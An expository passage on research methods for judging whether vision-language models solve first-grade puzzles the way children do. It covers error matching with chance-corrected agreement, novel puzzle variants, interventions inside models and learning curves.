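If a model solves a first-grade puzzle after training on trillions of words, its success doesn't show that it could have learned to do so from a child's experience. It might still solve the puzzle the way a child does, just as two people can learn long division at very different speeds and end up using the same steps.

A model that fails the puzzles is unlikely to have had too little text, but it could well have had too little data of other kinds. Tan and colleagues note that language models get much more language than people do but much less of every other kind of data. If a network trained only on what one child had seen and heard learned to solve the puzzles, we'd know that the child's experience contained enough information for some learner to solve them, but not whether the child had used that information in the same way.

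### Evidence about how a model solves a puzzle

To support a claim about process, researchers need a prediction that would probably fail if the claim were false. Similar average scores are usually a poor test. Sühr and colleagues point out that people average near the middle of the scale on a common personality test. Because about half the items are scored in reverse, a model that always gives the same answer also scores near the middle.

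A claim about one specific process is easier to test than the claim that a model "reasons like a child". Suppose the claim is that a model counts the objects in a picture one by one. The main alternative is that it recognises the kind of picture and gives the usual number. If a cat is drawn with five legs, a model that counts them correctly should answer five, while a model that gives the usual number should answer four.

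| Evidence | If the model counts one by one | If it gives the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | It does about as well with unusual arrangements | It does much worse with unusual arrangements |
| Errors | It is often off by one, especially with many objects | It often gives the number that is normal for such a picture |
| Interventions | Removing one object lowers its answer by one | Removing one object often changes nothing |
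| Learning curve | It masters small numbers before large ones | It masters common pictures first, whatever the number |

New variants of a puzzle are most informative when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the arrangement of the objects or how the wrong options were made. Children should try the variants too.

Matched errors are harder to interpret than they look, because any two solvers will fail some of the same puzzles by chance. If a child solves 70% and a model solves 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on

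0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of the puzzles. If they actually match on 70%, the agreement beyond chance is

(70% − 62%) ÷ (100% − 62%) = 0.21

on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With these accuracies they couldn't reach 1, because they don't solve the same number of puzzles. The agreement between two children is a better standard for judging the 0.21. If two children typically reach only 0.25, the model is nearly as similar to a child as another child is. It also helps to compare their wrong answers.

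Researchers can get stronger evidence about causes by intervening, but they should change as little as possible at a time. In VRIQ, o3's accuracy on rotation puzzles with real-world objects rose from 40% to 92% when it could run code. But the code let it turn and enlarge pictures, do calculations and spend more time on each puzzle, so it's unclear which of these it had needed.

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. If activity in part of a network seems to track the number of objects, they can change it from the pattern for four to the pattern for five and check whether the answer changes too. Sühr and colleagues see this as a major advantage over research with people. Researchers can alter a model's internal settings, training data or instructions, then start again with a fresh copy unaffected by the last test. They can't do this with a child, so a comparison has to rely on interventions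 that work for both, such as covering an object or giving a hint.

Learning curves can distinguish solvers that end up with the same score. Psychologists can follow children for years or compare children of different ages. To trace a model's learning, researchers need copies saved at different points in its training. Tan and colleagues knew of no major family of VLMs whose developers had released such copies. They also had no access to VLMs trained on children's experience that could write answers to the test. So they could compare small models with large ones but couldn't follow a single model as it learned.
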